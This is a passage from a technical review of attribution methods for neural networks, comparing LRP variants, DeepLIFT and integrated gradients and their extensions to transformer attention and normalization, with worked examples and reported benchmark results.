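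Treating ε as negligible, they find that LRP-ε has the same formula as gradient×input in ReLU networks. They interpret both methods as keeping only the first-order term of each input. This interpretation needs care, because their definition of first-order terms uses the derivative at the baseline, while gradient×input uses the derivative at the actual input. In the study-room function, the first-order terms around zero are 3, 0 and 0, but gradient×input gives 5, 2 and 2.

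The results for the αβ-rule, deep Taylor and DeepLIFT concern a single step, from one neuron to its inputs. The first version of DeepLIFT divides each Taylor term among its inputs in proportion to their exponents, so a term in $x_1^2x_2$ goes two-thirds to $x_1$ and one-third to $x_2$. This is because the neuron depends on its inputs only through the sum $\Delta z=\sum_i\Delta z_i$. Expanding $(\Delta z)^k$ and dividing every product in this way gives input $i$ a total of $\Delta z_i(\Delta z)^{k-1}$, which is the fraction $\Delta z_i/\Delta z$ that DeepLIFT assigns to it. Integrated gradients divides the terms of a whole network in the same way.

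For the αβ-rule, let $T$ stand for a single Taylor term. An input with a positive contribution receives

$$R_i=\alpha\Big[\psi_i+\sum_{T\text{ with }i\text{ and others}}c_i(T)\,T+\sum_{T\text{ with negative inputs only}}d_i\,T\Big].$$

Here $c_i(T)$ is the power of input $i$ in the term divided by the total power of the positive inputs in it, and $d_i=z_{ij}^+/z_j^+$. The last sum assigns input $i$ a share of effects in which it played no role. In the notation used here, inputs with negative contributions have a matching formula with $-\beta$ in place of $\alpha$, and they receive a share of the effects that the positive inputs produce among themselves. Deng and colleagues call both allocations mistaken. Their "deep Taylor" is the z⁺-rule, so the same formula applies with $\alpha=1$.

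A ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its corner, but Deng and colleagues prove that the interaction effects equal the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that can be calculated just by switching inputs on and off. In the worked neuron, with a baseline of zero, the first input alone produces an output of 3, the second alone produces 0, and both together produce 1, so their interaction is $1-3-0=-2$.

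| Rule | Where the first input's own effect of 3 goes | Where the interaction of −2 goes | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule | 3 to the first | −2 to the first | 1, 0 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 | 6 to the first, −3 to the second | −4 to the first, 2 to the second | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, 2017 version | 3 to the first | −1 to each | 2, −1 |

The αβ-rule and the later DeepLIFT give the same result here only by coincidence. DeepLIFT splits the interaction equally between the two inputs, while the αβ-rule doubles an effect that belongs to the first input and subtracts the excess from the second input's attribution.

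The z⁺-rule does not make this mistake on this neuron. Inputs with negative contributions cannot by themselves raise a ReLU's output above zero, so unless the neuron has a positive bias, they have no separate effect to misallocate. The objection applies at an output without a ReLU. In the network with the irrelevant input, the output is $h_1-h_2$ with activations 2 and 1. The z⁺-rule subtracts the second neuron's own effect of −1 from the first neuron's score, and the irrelevant input's wrong score starts with this subtraction.

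Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should assign each input's independent effect entirely to that input and divide the whole of each interaction among only the inputs involved in it. They also require the expansion to leave almost nothing unexplained. They find that the Shapley value, integrated gradients and the first version of DeepLIFT satisfy all these principles. Their formulas imply that the αβ-rule fails because it assigns effects to uninvolved inputs, and that removing one object at a time fails because it counts interactions repeatedly.

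These principles are a reasonable minimum and exclude some rules. But they permit any complete division of an interaction among the inputs involved, so they do not settle the disagreement between the Shapley value and integrated gradients described in the previous section.

A more serious limit is that a rule can satisfy the principles at every neuron but violate them in the network as a whole. At $(3,1)$, DeepLIFT gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$, the two equivalent networks from the previous section. Subtracting $g$ from $f$ gives a larger network whose output is always zero. It has no independent effects or interactions, so a method that follows the principles must score both inputs zero. The first version of DeepLIFT instead gives them −0.5 and 0.5.

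The experiments do not fill this gap. Deng and colleagues compared seven of their formulas with the scores the methods produce on polynomials and on a three-layer sigmoid network trained on handwritten digits, and found average errors below 3%. They left out LRP, deep Taylor and DeepLIFT because the formulas for these methods mainly explain single steps.

### Attribution as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* represents the backward pass as a game between two players. It builds on a 2025 result by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos, who proved that a ReLU network's output equals the value of such a game but did not connect this to attribution. Wojciech Samek, one of the paper's authors, is among LRP's original developers.

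In the Stopping Game, play begins at the output and moves down through the network. A position is a neuron together with the player whose turn it is. The player can stop the game or continue. Continuing yields a payoff equal to the neuron's bias and moves play to a randomly chosen neuron in the layer below, with probabilities proportional to the absolute weights. It also multiplies all later payoffs by the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight to the chosen neuron is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. Reaching an input yields a payoff equal to that input's value.

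Stopping is worth zero, so a player continues only if the neuron's total is positive, just as a ReLU passes on only positive values. At equilibrium, neither player could do better by deciding differently at any position. By the paper's first theorem, the gradient for an input is then the weighted frequency with which the first player reaches that input, minus the same quantity for the opponent.

In the two-neuron network of the first section, with $f=2h_1+5h_2$, $h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and input $(3,1)$, play moves from the output to $h_1$ with probability 2/7 and to $h_2$ with probability 5/7, and the factor is 7. Play stops at $h_2$, which is inactive. From $h_1$ it moves to each input with probability 1/2, and the factor is 2. The first player therefore arrives at $x_1$ with weight $7\cdot\tfrac27\cdot2\cdot\tfrac12=2$, and the opponent arrives at $x_2$ with the same weight. Subtracting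 the opponent's weight from the first player's at each input gives the gradient, $(2,-2)$.

The αβ-rule needs a different game, since its shares depend on the activations as well as the weights. In the Routing Game, a player who continues enters either a positive stream, which contains the neuron's positive contributions, or a negative stream, which contains the negative contributions and passes the turn to the opponent. The player to move then chooses probabilities $\pi_i$ for going to each neuron below. The payoff for going to neuron $i$ is the logarithm of the size of its contribution, and the player also receives a bonus for keeping the choice spread out. The bonus is the entropy of the probabilities multiplied by a temperature $\tau$:

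$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i\pi_i\log|z_{ij}|-\tau\sum_i\pi_i\log\pi_i.$$

The best choice makes $\pi_i$ proportional to $|z_{ij}|^{1/\tau}$. For positive contributions of 6 and 2, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1. They become 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.63 and 0.37 at a temperature of 2. At temperature 1, the player divides play in proportion to the contributions, as the αβ-rule divides the relevance of each sign. The bias and the stabiliser are additional destinations that end the game, and the stabiliser has a payoff of $\log\varepsilon$. The second theorem is that, at temperature 1, the αβ-rule's relevance for every neuron and input equals the output times the difference between the two players' weighted arrivals.

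#### What the game leaves open

*Playing the Network Backward* says that the Routing Game solves a problem that deep Taylor decomposition left open, the mathematical modelling of the αβ-rule for all α and β. The game does describe the rule for all these values, but α and β are applied only afterwards, as weights on the arrivals counted through the positive and negative streams, and do not affect the players' payoffs or choices. The equilibrium is therefore the same for $\alpha=1$, $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=5$, and gives no reason to prefer any of them.

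The game does provide some support for temperature 1. The value of a stream is then the logarithm of the sum of its contributions, the same sum that the network computed. At other temperatures, solving the whole game again would no longer reproduce the network's activations, so the paper changes the temperature only in the players' routing choices and keeps the values from temperature 1. The match with the network at temperature 1 is an argument for dividing relevance of one sign in proportion to the contributions, but only if one already accepts logarithmic payoffs and an entropy bonus. With squared weights as payoffs, for instance, the same construction would produce the shares of the w²-rule. The paper acknowledges that other choices are possible by calling its results "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities".

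The description is useful for inventing variants. Lowering the temperature concentrates relevance on the strongest paths. A risk-averse player judges each neuron by a pessimistic estimate of its total, so it avoids neurons whose values are sensitive to noise in the input. The paper tests such variants on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the image transformer ViT-B/16, after searching a total of 2,021 settings across all the methods.

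The results for ViT-B/16 on 565 test images depend heavily on the variant. The localization score measures how well the relevance stays within the object's outline. The perturbation score is the output that remains during a perturbation test, and the instability score measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly.

| Method | Localization (higher is better) | Perturbation (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
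|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-rule, α = 2, temperature 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Game variant chosen for localization, temperature 0.4 | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| γ-rule, γ = 2 | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |

The selected variant localizes objects better than any competing method, including on PASCAL VOC photographs without new tuning. But the rule that the theorem covers localizes worse than the γ-rule and AttnLRP. Changing the temperature from 1 produces the improvement, but it also makes the map less stable and less successful in the perturbation test. If a network uses the background, a map that stays inside the object is also wrong, and the paper warns that sharper routing can remove relevant evidence outside the object's outline.

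#### Paths and heatmaps

A heatmap records where play ends, but many different sets of paths can end in the same places. *Playing the Network Backward* therefore compares the paths directly. If $\Pi_A(\zeta)$ and $\Pi_B(\zeta)$ are the probabilities of path $\zeta$ in two backward passes, their Hellinger distance is

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_\zeta\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. One backward pass is enough to calculate it.

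When the researchers randomized a network's layers from the output down, the distance between paths rose at the first randomized layer and stayed near the level for two entirely random networks. The heatmaps changed less. On ViT-B/16, the αβ-rule's map for the fully randomized network still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of all the methods. Across images, the distance between paths was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps.

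This means that information is lost when the paths are added up, which agrees with the rank-one argument. In that argument's two-neuron example, paths for class 1 start at one neuron and paths for class 2 start at the other, so the two sets are disjoint and $H=1$. The heatmaps still become indistinguishable after eleven layers.

A large distance is also easy to obtain in a deep network. If the two backward passes overlap by 80% at every layer, the overlap of whole paths after 16 layers is $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%, and the distance is 0.99. The measure therefore shows that the calculation changed, but not that the change was important. The difference in paths doesn't help someone who looks only at the heatmap, and the paper accepts that the failure of the maps in the randomization test "stands".

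### Limits on the size of scores

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, a 2025 preprint that appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, proves a guarantee about the reliability of attributions averaged over many altered copies of an image, such as copies with added noise or different colours. Its first author, Alexander Binder, also helped to develop LRP. People average attributions this way in medical imaging and in SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues' method for reducing noise in gradients.

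The average of $m$ independent maps approaches its long-run value at a rate of $1/\sqrt m$. How close it is for a given $m$ depends on the range within which a single score can vary. With probability $1-\delta$, the error for one score is at most

$$(\text{largest}-\text{smallest possible score})\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For the αβ-rule, the range of the relevance scores does not depend on the size of the network's weights. Assuming one unit of relevance at the output, no biases, and $\alpha=1+\beta$, the paper proves that after $t$ layers with $\beta>0$, the positive scores sum to at most $2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$ and the negative scores to at least $-2^{t-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{t-1}$. For the z⁺-rule, where $\beta=0$, every score lies between 0 and 1. The corresponding bound for the gradient contains the product of the norms of all the weight matrices.

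The proof treats positive and negative contributions separately. A neuron distributes $1+\beta$ times its relevance among the inputs with positive contributions and $-\beta$ times its relevance among those with negative contributions. The shares within each group add up to 1, whatever the weights are, so the total absolute relevance can grow by a factor of at most $1+2\beta$ per layer.

The bounds differ enormously between rules. For a network with 16 layers and $\alpha=2$, the paper's formula allows a range of about 3.2 billion, and the growth factor of 3 per layer gives a tighter limit of $3^{16}$, or about 43 million. The range for the z⁺-rule is 1, but even that is large compared with the average score, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels divides one unit of relevance among about 50,000 pixels. With this range, the inequality would require more than four billion copies of the image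 to guarantee with 95% probability that the error in a single score is no larger than the average score. The bounds help compare rules, but they are far too loose to certify a heatmap.

#### The condition on γ

The γ-rule divides by $(1+\gamma)z_j^+-|z_j^-|$ when biases are left out, and this can come close to zero. With $\gamma=10$, a positive contribution of 1 and a negative one of −10.9 leave a denominator of 0.1, so the neuron splits one unit of relevance into 110 and −109. The paper's bound for this rule requires $\gamma>1$ and, for every neuron with any positive contribution,

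$$\frac{|z_j^-|}{\sqrt\gamma}<z_j^+.$$

γ must exceed the square of the ratio of the negative to the positive contributions. If the negative contributions are ten times as strong as the positive ones, γ must exceed 100.

An active ReLU neuron without a positive bias always meets the condition, because its positive contributions outweigh its negative ones. Inactive ReLU neurons have no relevance to divide. Difficulties arise with positive biases and with newer activation functions that let some negative values through, such as those in EfficientNet and the Swin transformer. In these cases, the right value of γ can vary between neurons and between images.

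The published version adds an automatically tuned rule called lifted-γ. Its experiments compared two average attributions for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, calculated from separate sets of altered copies, and measured the distance between them. For EfficientNet with 100 noisy copies and $\gamma=100$, the distance for the plain γ-rule was about ten times as large as for the gradient. With lifted-γ, it was 470 times smaller than for the gradient. For the Swin transformer, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* shows that a plain γ of 10 is too low and a γ of 1,000 is suitable, and presents lifted-γ with a starting value of 10 as the tuned alternative.

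Much of this advantage comes from scale. LRP divides a fixed total of relevance, while a gradient can have any size, so the gradient's averages can be far apart simply because its values are large. After the researchers rescaled all maps to the same length, the distance for lifted-γ in the EfficientNet comparison was about 1.7 times the gradient's. On ResNet-50, the z⁺-rule kept a small advantage over the gradient under added noise, but the αβ-rule with $\alpha=2$ was about twice as unstable.

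#### Stability and faithfulness

Independence from weight norms explains only part of why LRP responds so little to randomized weights, though the paper presents it as the explanation. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten leaves the αβ-rule's shares unchanged, while the gradient becomes ten times as large. But randomization also changes which inputs have large weights. A rule could give all the relevance to one pixel before randomization and all of it to another afterwards, and both maps would respect the bound. Because the bound limits only the size of the scores, something else, such as the convergence to rank one, must explain why the scores stay in the same places when heatmaps remain similar.

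Selecting rules for a small range would favour the z⁺-rule, which loses the most information about the class. It would favour even more strongly a rule that ignores the network and spreads the relevance evenly over all pixels, since its scores never vary. Stable scores are useful only if they also carry information about the model. In the paper's perturbation tests on 1,000 images, LRP's maps became less faithful when β was too high or γ too low. The bounds are also weak at these settings, but the theory does not predict how faithful a map will be. According to the preprint, LRP's properties and the mechanisms behind its high faithfulness "remain insufficiently understood".

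## Extending the rules to transformers

The rules described so far apply to weighted sums whose weights are fixed after training. Transformers also multiply activations by one another and rescale them, and these rules do not cover those operations.

### Attention, softmax and layer normalization

A transformer represents a text or image as a sequence of tokens (word pieces or image patches), each with its own vector. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head multiplies the token vectors by learned matrices to get queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and computes

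$$Z=\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d},\qquad A_{ji}=\frac{e^{Z_{ji}}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{jk}}},\qquad O=AV,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The logit $Z_{ji}$ measures how well token $j$'s query matches token $i$'s key. The softmax function turns each row of logits into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to 1. The output for token $j$ is the average of the values under these weights. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation:

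$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\varepsilon}}.$$

Gradient×input does not conserve relevance through these steps. If multiplying all inputs of a function by $t$ multiplies its output by $t^k$, the gradient×input scores add up to $k$ times the output. In a ReLU network without biases, $k$ is 1, so relevance is conserved. For the product of an attention weight and a value, $k$ is 2, so the scores add up to twice the output. For normalization, doubling the activations also doubles their standard deviation and leaves the output unchanged, so $k$ is 0 and the scores add up to zero, apart from the effect of ε.

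The softmax has no such $k$. If all logits are zero, each of $N$ tokens still gets a weight of $1/N$, so there is no natural zero point from which to measure a logit's contribution. Softmax and normalization also make every output depend on all the inputs.

A two-input example shows the problem with normalization. RMSNorm, a variant common in language models, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. With inputs 3 and 4, the divisor is 3.54 and the first output is 0.85. Gradient×input gives the inputs scores of 0.54 and −0.54 for that output. The negative score makes some sense, since setting the second input to zero would raise the output to 1.41. But the scores add to zero, so they can't be shares of the output of 0.85.

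### Dividing a product

Take a single attention weight $a=0.5$ and a single value $v=4$, with output $y=av=2$.

| Rule | Score of $a$ | Score of $v$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Halving | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention treated as fixed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Gradient×input gives each factor the whole effect of removing it, which counts the output twice. Halving these scores and treating attention as fixed both conserve relevance, but they measure different things. Suppose both factors start at zero and are restored one at a time. If the attention weight is restored first, the output doesn't change, and restoring the value then adds 2. Treating attention as fixed gives the same scores, so they measure what the value contributes once the attention weight is in place. Halving averages the contributions over both orders, which gives the Shapley value with a baseline of zero.

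Holding the attention weights fixed can miss a real influence on the output. Suppose a query determines whether a head reads a token with value 4 or a token with value 0. Changing the query changes the output from 4 to 0, yet the query receives no relevance.

### Conservative propagation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated how far gradient×input departs from conservation in each component. They write an attention head's output as $y_j=\sum_i x_ip_{ij}$, where $p_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $i$, and treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer. Let $x'_j$ be the tokens that supply the queries and $q_{ij}$ the logits. If the logits and the token vectors both average to zero under the attention weights, then

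$$\sum_iR(x_i)+\sum_jR(x'_j)=\sum_jR(y_j)+2\sum_j\mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The covariance is over the tokens that position $j$ attends to, and it is unlikely to be zero because the logits are computed from the token vectors. For layer normalization, the fraction of relevance that remains is $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x])$. With a variance of 1 and a typical $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, this fraction is about one millionth.

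Their remedy, conservative propagation, holds the attention weights and the divisor in the normalization fixed during the backward pass. What remains in both places is a linear layer, to which LRP-0 applies. For an attention head the rule is

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_ip_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j),$$

and the queries get nothing. This is the same choice as in the rule for long short-term memory networks that gives the signal everything and the gate nothing. In practice, users mark the fixed quantities as constants in the code and run gradient×input on the altered network.

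That implementation also gives the scores a precise meaning. If a transformer has ReLU neurons and no biases, fixing its attention weights and divisors turns it into an ordinary ReLU network, so LRP-0's guarantee about reducing an input within a linear region applies to each token's vector. This guarantee is a reason to use the rule besides conservation, and one can test it by running the model with the attention weights and divisors held constant.

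The guarantee does not extend to the model as it normally runs, because the model recomputes the values held fixed. In the RMSNorm example, conservative propagation gives the two inputs scores of 0.85 and 0. Halving the second input would leave the output unchanged if the divisor were fixed, but in the real layer it raises the output from 0.85 to 1.18.

Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. For text, they replaced every word in a sentence with an "unknown" token, then restored the words in order of relevance. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better.

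| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Hate-speech tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
| Normalization divisor fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
| Both fixed | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 |

Most of the gain comes from the normalization rule. Across the nine datasets, holding only the divisor constant improved the score by 0.005 to 0.083, while holding only the attention weights constant changed it by between −0.009 and +0.025. The attention rule mattered more in a second test that removed the least relevant words first. On SST-2, the error in that test was 2.10 for gradient×input, 1.78 with only the divisor held constant, and 1.56 with both held constant.

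With both changes, the sum of the scores closely matched the model's output, apart from small deviations that probably come from biases. For gradient×input on the digits, the sum was almost anticorrelated with the output.

The method used the ordinary gradient for the activation functions between linear layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out this gap in early implementations and describes the identity rule, which passes a neuron's relevance through its activation function unchanged. The choice makes no difference for a ReLU, but many transformers use GELU, a smooth function that lets small negative values through. With GELU, the gradient passes down 1.29 times the relevance it receives at an input of 1, and −0.53 times at an input of −1, which reverses the sign.

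### AttnLRP

Conservative propagation assigns no relevance to queries and keys, so it can't help someone who wants to know why a head attended where it did. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, set out to send relevance through the whole attention mechanism. They expand each operation to first order around a reference point and give input $i$ the share

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{f_j(x)}.$$

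The part of $f_j$ that the linear terms do not cover counts as a bias, which can absorb relevance. The paper places this within deep Taylor decomposition and keeps that theory's assumption that relevance is the function's value times a constant, but its reference points need not be roots. For softmax, the reference point is the input itself, so the formula is gradient×input applied to that one operation.

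For a softmax with logits $z_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the resulting rule is

$$R(z_i)=z_i\Big(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_jR(s_j)\Big).$$

Suppose the logits are 1 and 0, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and one unit of relevance arrives at the first weight. The logits receive 0.27 and 0, and the bias absorbs the remaining 0.73. Now add 1 to both logits. The attention weights stay the same, but the scores become 0.54 and −0.27. The total is still 0.27, but how it divides depends on where zero happens to lie. (In the full method, this effect cancels at the next step down if biases there absorb their own share of the relevance.)

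Achtibat and colleagues deliberately gave up conservation at the softmax. They argue that its output of $1/N$ when all logits are zero acts like a bias and should keep its share of the relevance. Earlier variants passed all the relevance to the logits, so even a logit of zero could receive some. The next rule divides that relevance by the logit plus a tiny ε, which can produce very large scores. In an example with the language model LLaMA 2-7b, scores reached about $10^{15}$ under these variants, compared with about 4 under AttnLRP or conservative propagation.

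For matrix products, AttnLRP combines LRP-ε with halving:

$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp}).$$

The values receive the same terms, summed over $j$ instead of $p$. The queries and keys share the logits' relevance in the same way. The Shapley value also splits a single product equally between its two factors, which supports the halving rule independently of Taylor expansion, but only for one multiplication at a time.

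The derivation for normalization is weaker. It expands around zero and arrives at the identity rule, which treats the divisor as fixed, as conservative propagation does. At zero, only ε remains under the square root, so with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ the slope is 1,000. For an activation of 1 and a variance of 1, the linear term is therefore 1,000, while the true output is about 1. A bias of −999 makes up the difference, and the proof counts this bias as part of the input. The same argument would give the identity rule to any function whose expansion leaves only one input, however poor the expansion is, so the Taylor expansion does not justify the rule, though the rule may still be a good one.

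#### Reported results

Achtibat and colleagues used a perturbation test that removes the most relevant features first in one run and the least relevant first in the other. The score is the area between the two output curves. The table also includes question answering with Mixtral 8x7b, scored by how often the token ranked most relevant lies in the correct answer.

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, answers |
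|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Conservative propagation | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Conservative propagation with γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP did best on all four, but the image column provides little evidence about the attention rules. AttnLRP used the γ-rule in that model's linear layers, and adding the same rule to conservative propagation raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06. The softmax and product rules account for at most the remaining 0.13 of AttnLRP's lead. The paper recommends bypassing the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters, and says that tuning γ remains crucial there.

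The language results are better evidence for the new rules. The gap was largest on Mixtral, which routes each token to specialised subnetworks and so has extra softmax functions and products. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention, the accuracies were 0.94 and 0.91. The paper concedes that looking for the answer token is an imperfect check, because a model also uses other parts of the text.

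AttnLRP also scores hidden neurons. In one demonstration, the small language model Phi-1.5 answered "Arctic" to a prompt about where the ice bear lives, and one of the highest-scoring neurons responded to texts about cold. When the researchers switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. An intervention like this tests a score more directly than a heatmap does, but amplifying the second neuron may have caused much of the change, and a few chosen examples don't show how reliable the ranking is.

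### Comparison with removing one token at a time

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, October 2025) compared both methods with the leave-one-out score, the fall in the output when a single feature is removed. This score depends only on the function the model computes, but it needs a separate forward pass for each feature. In a linear network, LRP gives the same scores in one backward pass, so it could be a faster substitute if the two also agreed in transformers.

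AttnLRP's product rule violates implementation invariance. The proof uses the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$, where the output is 24.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Halving, computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The Shapley value of the whole function is 8 for each number. Halving gives the Shapley value for each multiplication on its own, but halving at successive multiplications divides the total unfairly, in a way that depends on the brackets.

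The same can happen in linear attention, which omits the softmax, so $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ give the same result. Halving the relevance at each product sends half of it to the values in the first case and a quarter in the second. You et al. built both versions with shared weights and trained them on 14 by 14 pixel images of handwritten digits, reaching 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other.

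Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, as its axioms require, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. Implementation invariance therefore doesn't ensure that scores agree with the effect of removing a pixel.

Standard attention applies a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping. The counterexample shows that the product rule lacks a general justification, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary transformer's scores would vary between equivalent implementations.

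#### Results on BERT

The other experiment used BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of short sentences (SST) and long film reviews (IMDB). You et al. removed each token by masking it from attention, then correlated the resulting change in the predicted class's score with the attributions. They also ran the two-way perturbation test.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, perturbation | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, perturbation |
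|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On the short sentences, conservative propagation correlated with leave-one-out far more strongly than AttnLRP did, though AttnLRP scored slightly higher in the perturbation test. On the long reviews, the two methods correlated with leave-one-out almost equally.

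You et al. attribute the problem to the softmax rule and suggest two ways it could fail. If the logits are uniform, the head averages over all tokens by default, and LRP spreads relevance over them although none may matter by itself. If the logits are large but similar, the attention looks flat, and a first-order expansion misses the large effect of removing one token.

To locate the error, they bypassed the softmax in only some layers. On SST, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.38 when they bypassed it in the last three layers and to 0.55 when they bypassed it in the last six, slightly higher than with all twelve. Bypassing it in the first six raised the correlation only to 0.29. They conclude that middle and later layers cause most of the error, but the correlations on IMDB do not follow this pattern. Bypassing the softmax in the last two layers lowered the IMDB correlation from 0.25 to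 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from bypassing it in the first seven to nine.

Bypassing the softmax also changes the product rule, because the values then receive all the relevance instead of half. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Keeping the softmax rule while varying how relevance is split between weights and values would help separate them.

Leave-one-out is also an imperfect reference. If two words in a review carry the same information, removing either one alone may not change the output, in which case both score zero. You et al. mention correlated features as a possible reason for the small improvement on IMDB. On those reviews, leave-one-out did much worse in the perturbation test than the two methods it was meant to evaluate, although the test removed blocks of 16 tokens while the scores came from removing single tokens. When the output is the product of three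 inputs, leave-one-out assigns the full output to each input, so its scores add up to three times the output and no method that conserves relevance can match them.

Which method is better therefore depends on what the user wants to know. In this model, conservative propagation better approximates the effect of deleting a single word from a short sentence. The paper suggests treating a whole attention block as one unit, which might remove the dependence on brackets, but leaves this to future work.

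### New rules since 2025

#### Positions

Transformers need information about token order, so many add a position vector to each word's vector. Ali and colleagues assigned relevance to the sum of the two vectors, which conserves relevance but doesn't show how much of a token's score comes from the word and how much from its position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution "the missing ingredient" for explaining transformers.

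The older LRP-0 rule can already handle an added position vector by dividing the relevance of the sum between the word and the position. Reporting only the word's share would break conservation.

Rotary encodings, which many recent language models use, are harder to handle. They rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so position affects only the attention weights. Conservative propagation therefore gives position a score of exactly zero, even in a head that always attends to the previous token and whose output changes completely when the words are reordered. AttnLRP sends relevance to the rotated queries and keys, but one still has to decide how much of it belongs to the rotation, because conservation doesn't determine that share.

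#### Rules for single operations

LRP software usually needs a hand-adapted copy of every model. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this with DynamicLRP, which defines rules for 47 elementary operations such as adding, multiplying and reshaping. Their program follows the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps to calculate gradients. This record lacks some values that LRP needs. For example, the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on the numbers added, so the software doesn't store them. When values are missing, the program postpones the division that needs them, recovers them from operations further down, and then completes the step.

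DynamicLRP's rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including speech recognisers and Mamba, a language model without attention. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 in the two-way perturbation test, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP library. On ViT-B/16, it matched AttnLRP's score of 1.46 and ran about 60% faster, but used more memory. In the ViT-B/16 test, Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the final product in each attention block, so the result shows that DynamicLRP can reproduce a known method but does not test new rules for attention.

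The rule they give for addition has a more basic problem. For $c=a+b$, it divides relevance by absolute size:

$$R_a=\frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}\,R_c,\qquad R_b=\frac{|b|}{|a|+|b|}\,R_c.$$

Bach and colleagues had rejected this division for linear classifiers because it gives every feature's relevance the same sign as the prediction. The result also depends on the order of addition. For one unit of relevance and the sum $3-2+1$, adding from the left gives shares of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, while adding from the right gives 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. LRP-0 gives 1.5, −1 and 0.5 in either order. Working with elementary operations makes LRP easier to apply to new models, but it also means that more arbitrary details of the code can change the explanation.

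Lee and Millan Arias justify the rules using conservation and deep Taylor decomposition. Both orders of addition satisfy conservation, and the Taylor derivation does not hold in deep networks.

#### Integrated gradients in each layer

A general formula could replace the hand-made rules. Integrated gradients is an obvious candidate, because it is complete and one can apply it to each layer separately. For the product $av$ with a baseline of zero, it gives

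$$a\int_0^1 tv\,dt=\frac{av}{2}$$

to each factor. This is halving again, now derived from a method with a uniqueness theorem. But the theorem concerns a whole function. Applied to each multiplication in turn, integrated gradients gives $x_1x_2x_3$ the same scores as AttnLRP, 6, 6 and 12 or 12, 6 and 6. Applied once to the whole function, it gives 8, 8 and 8.

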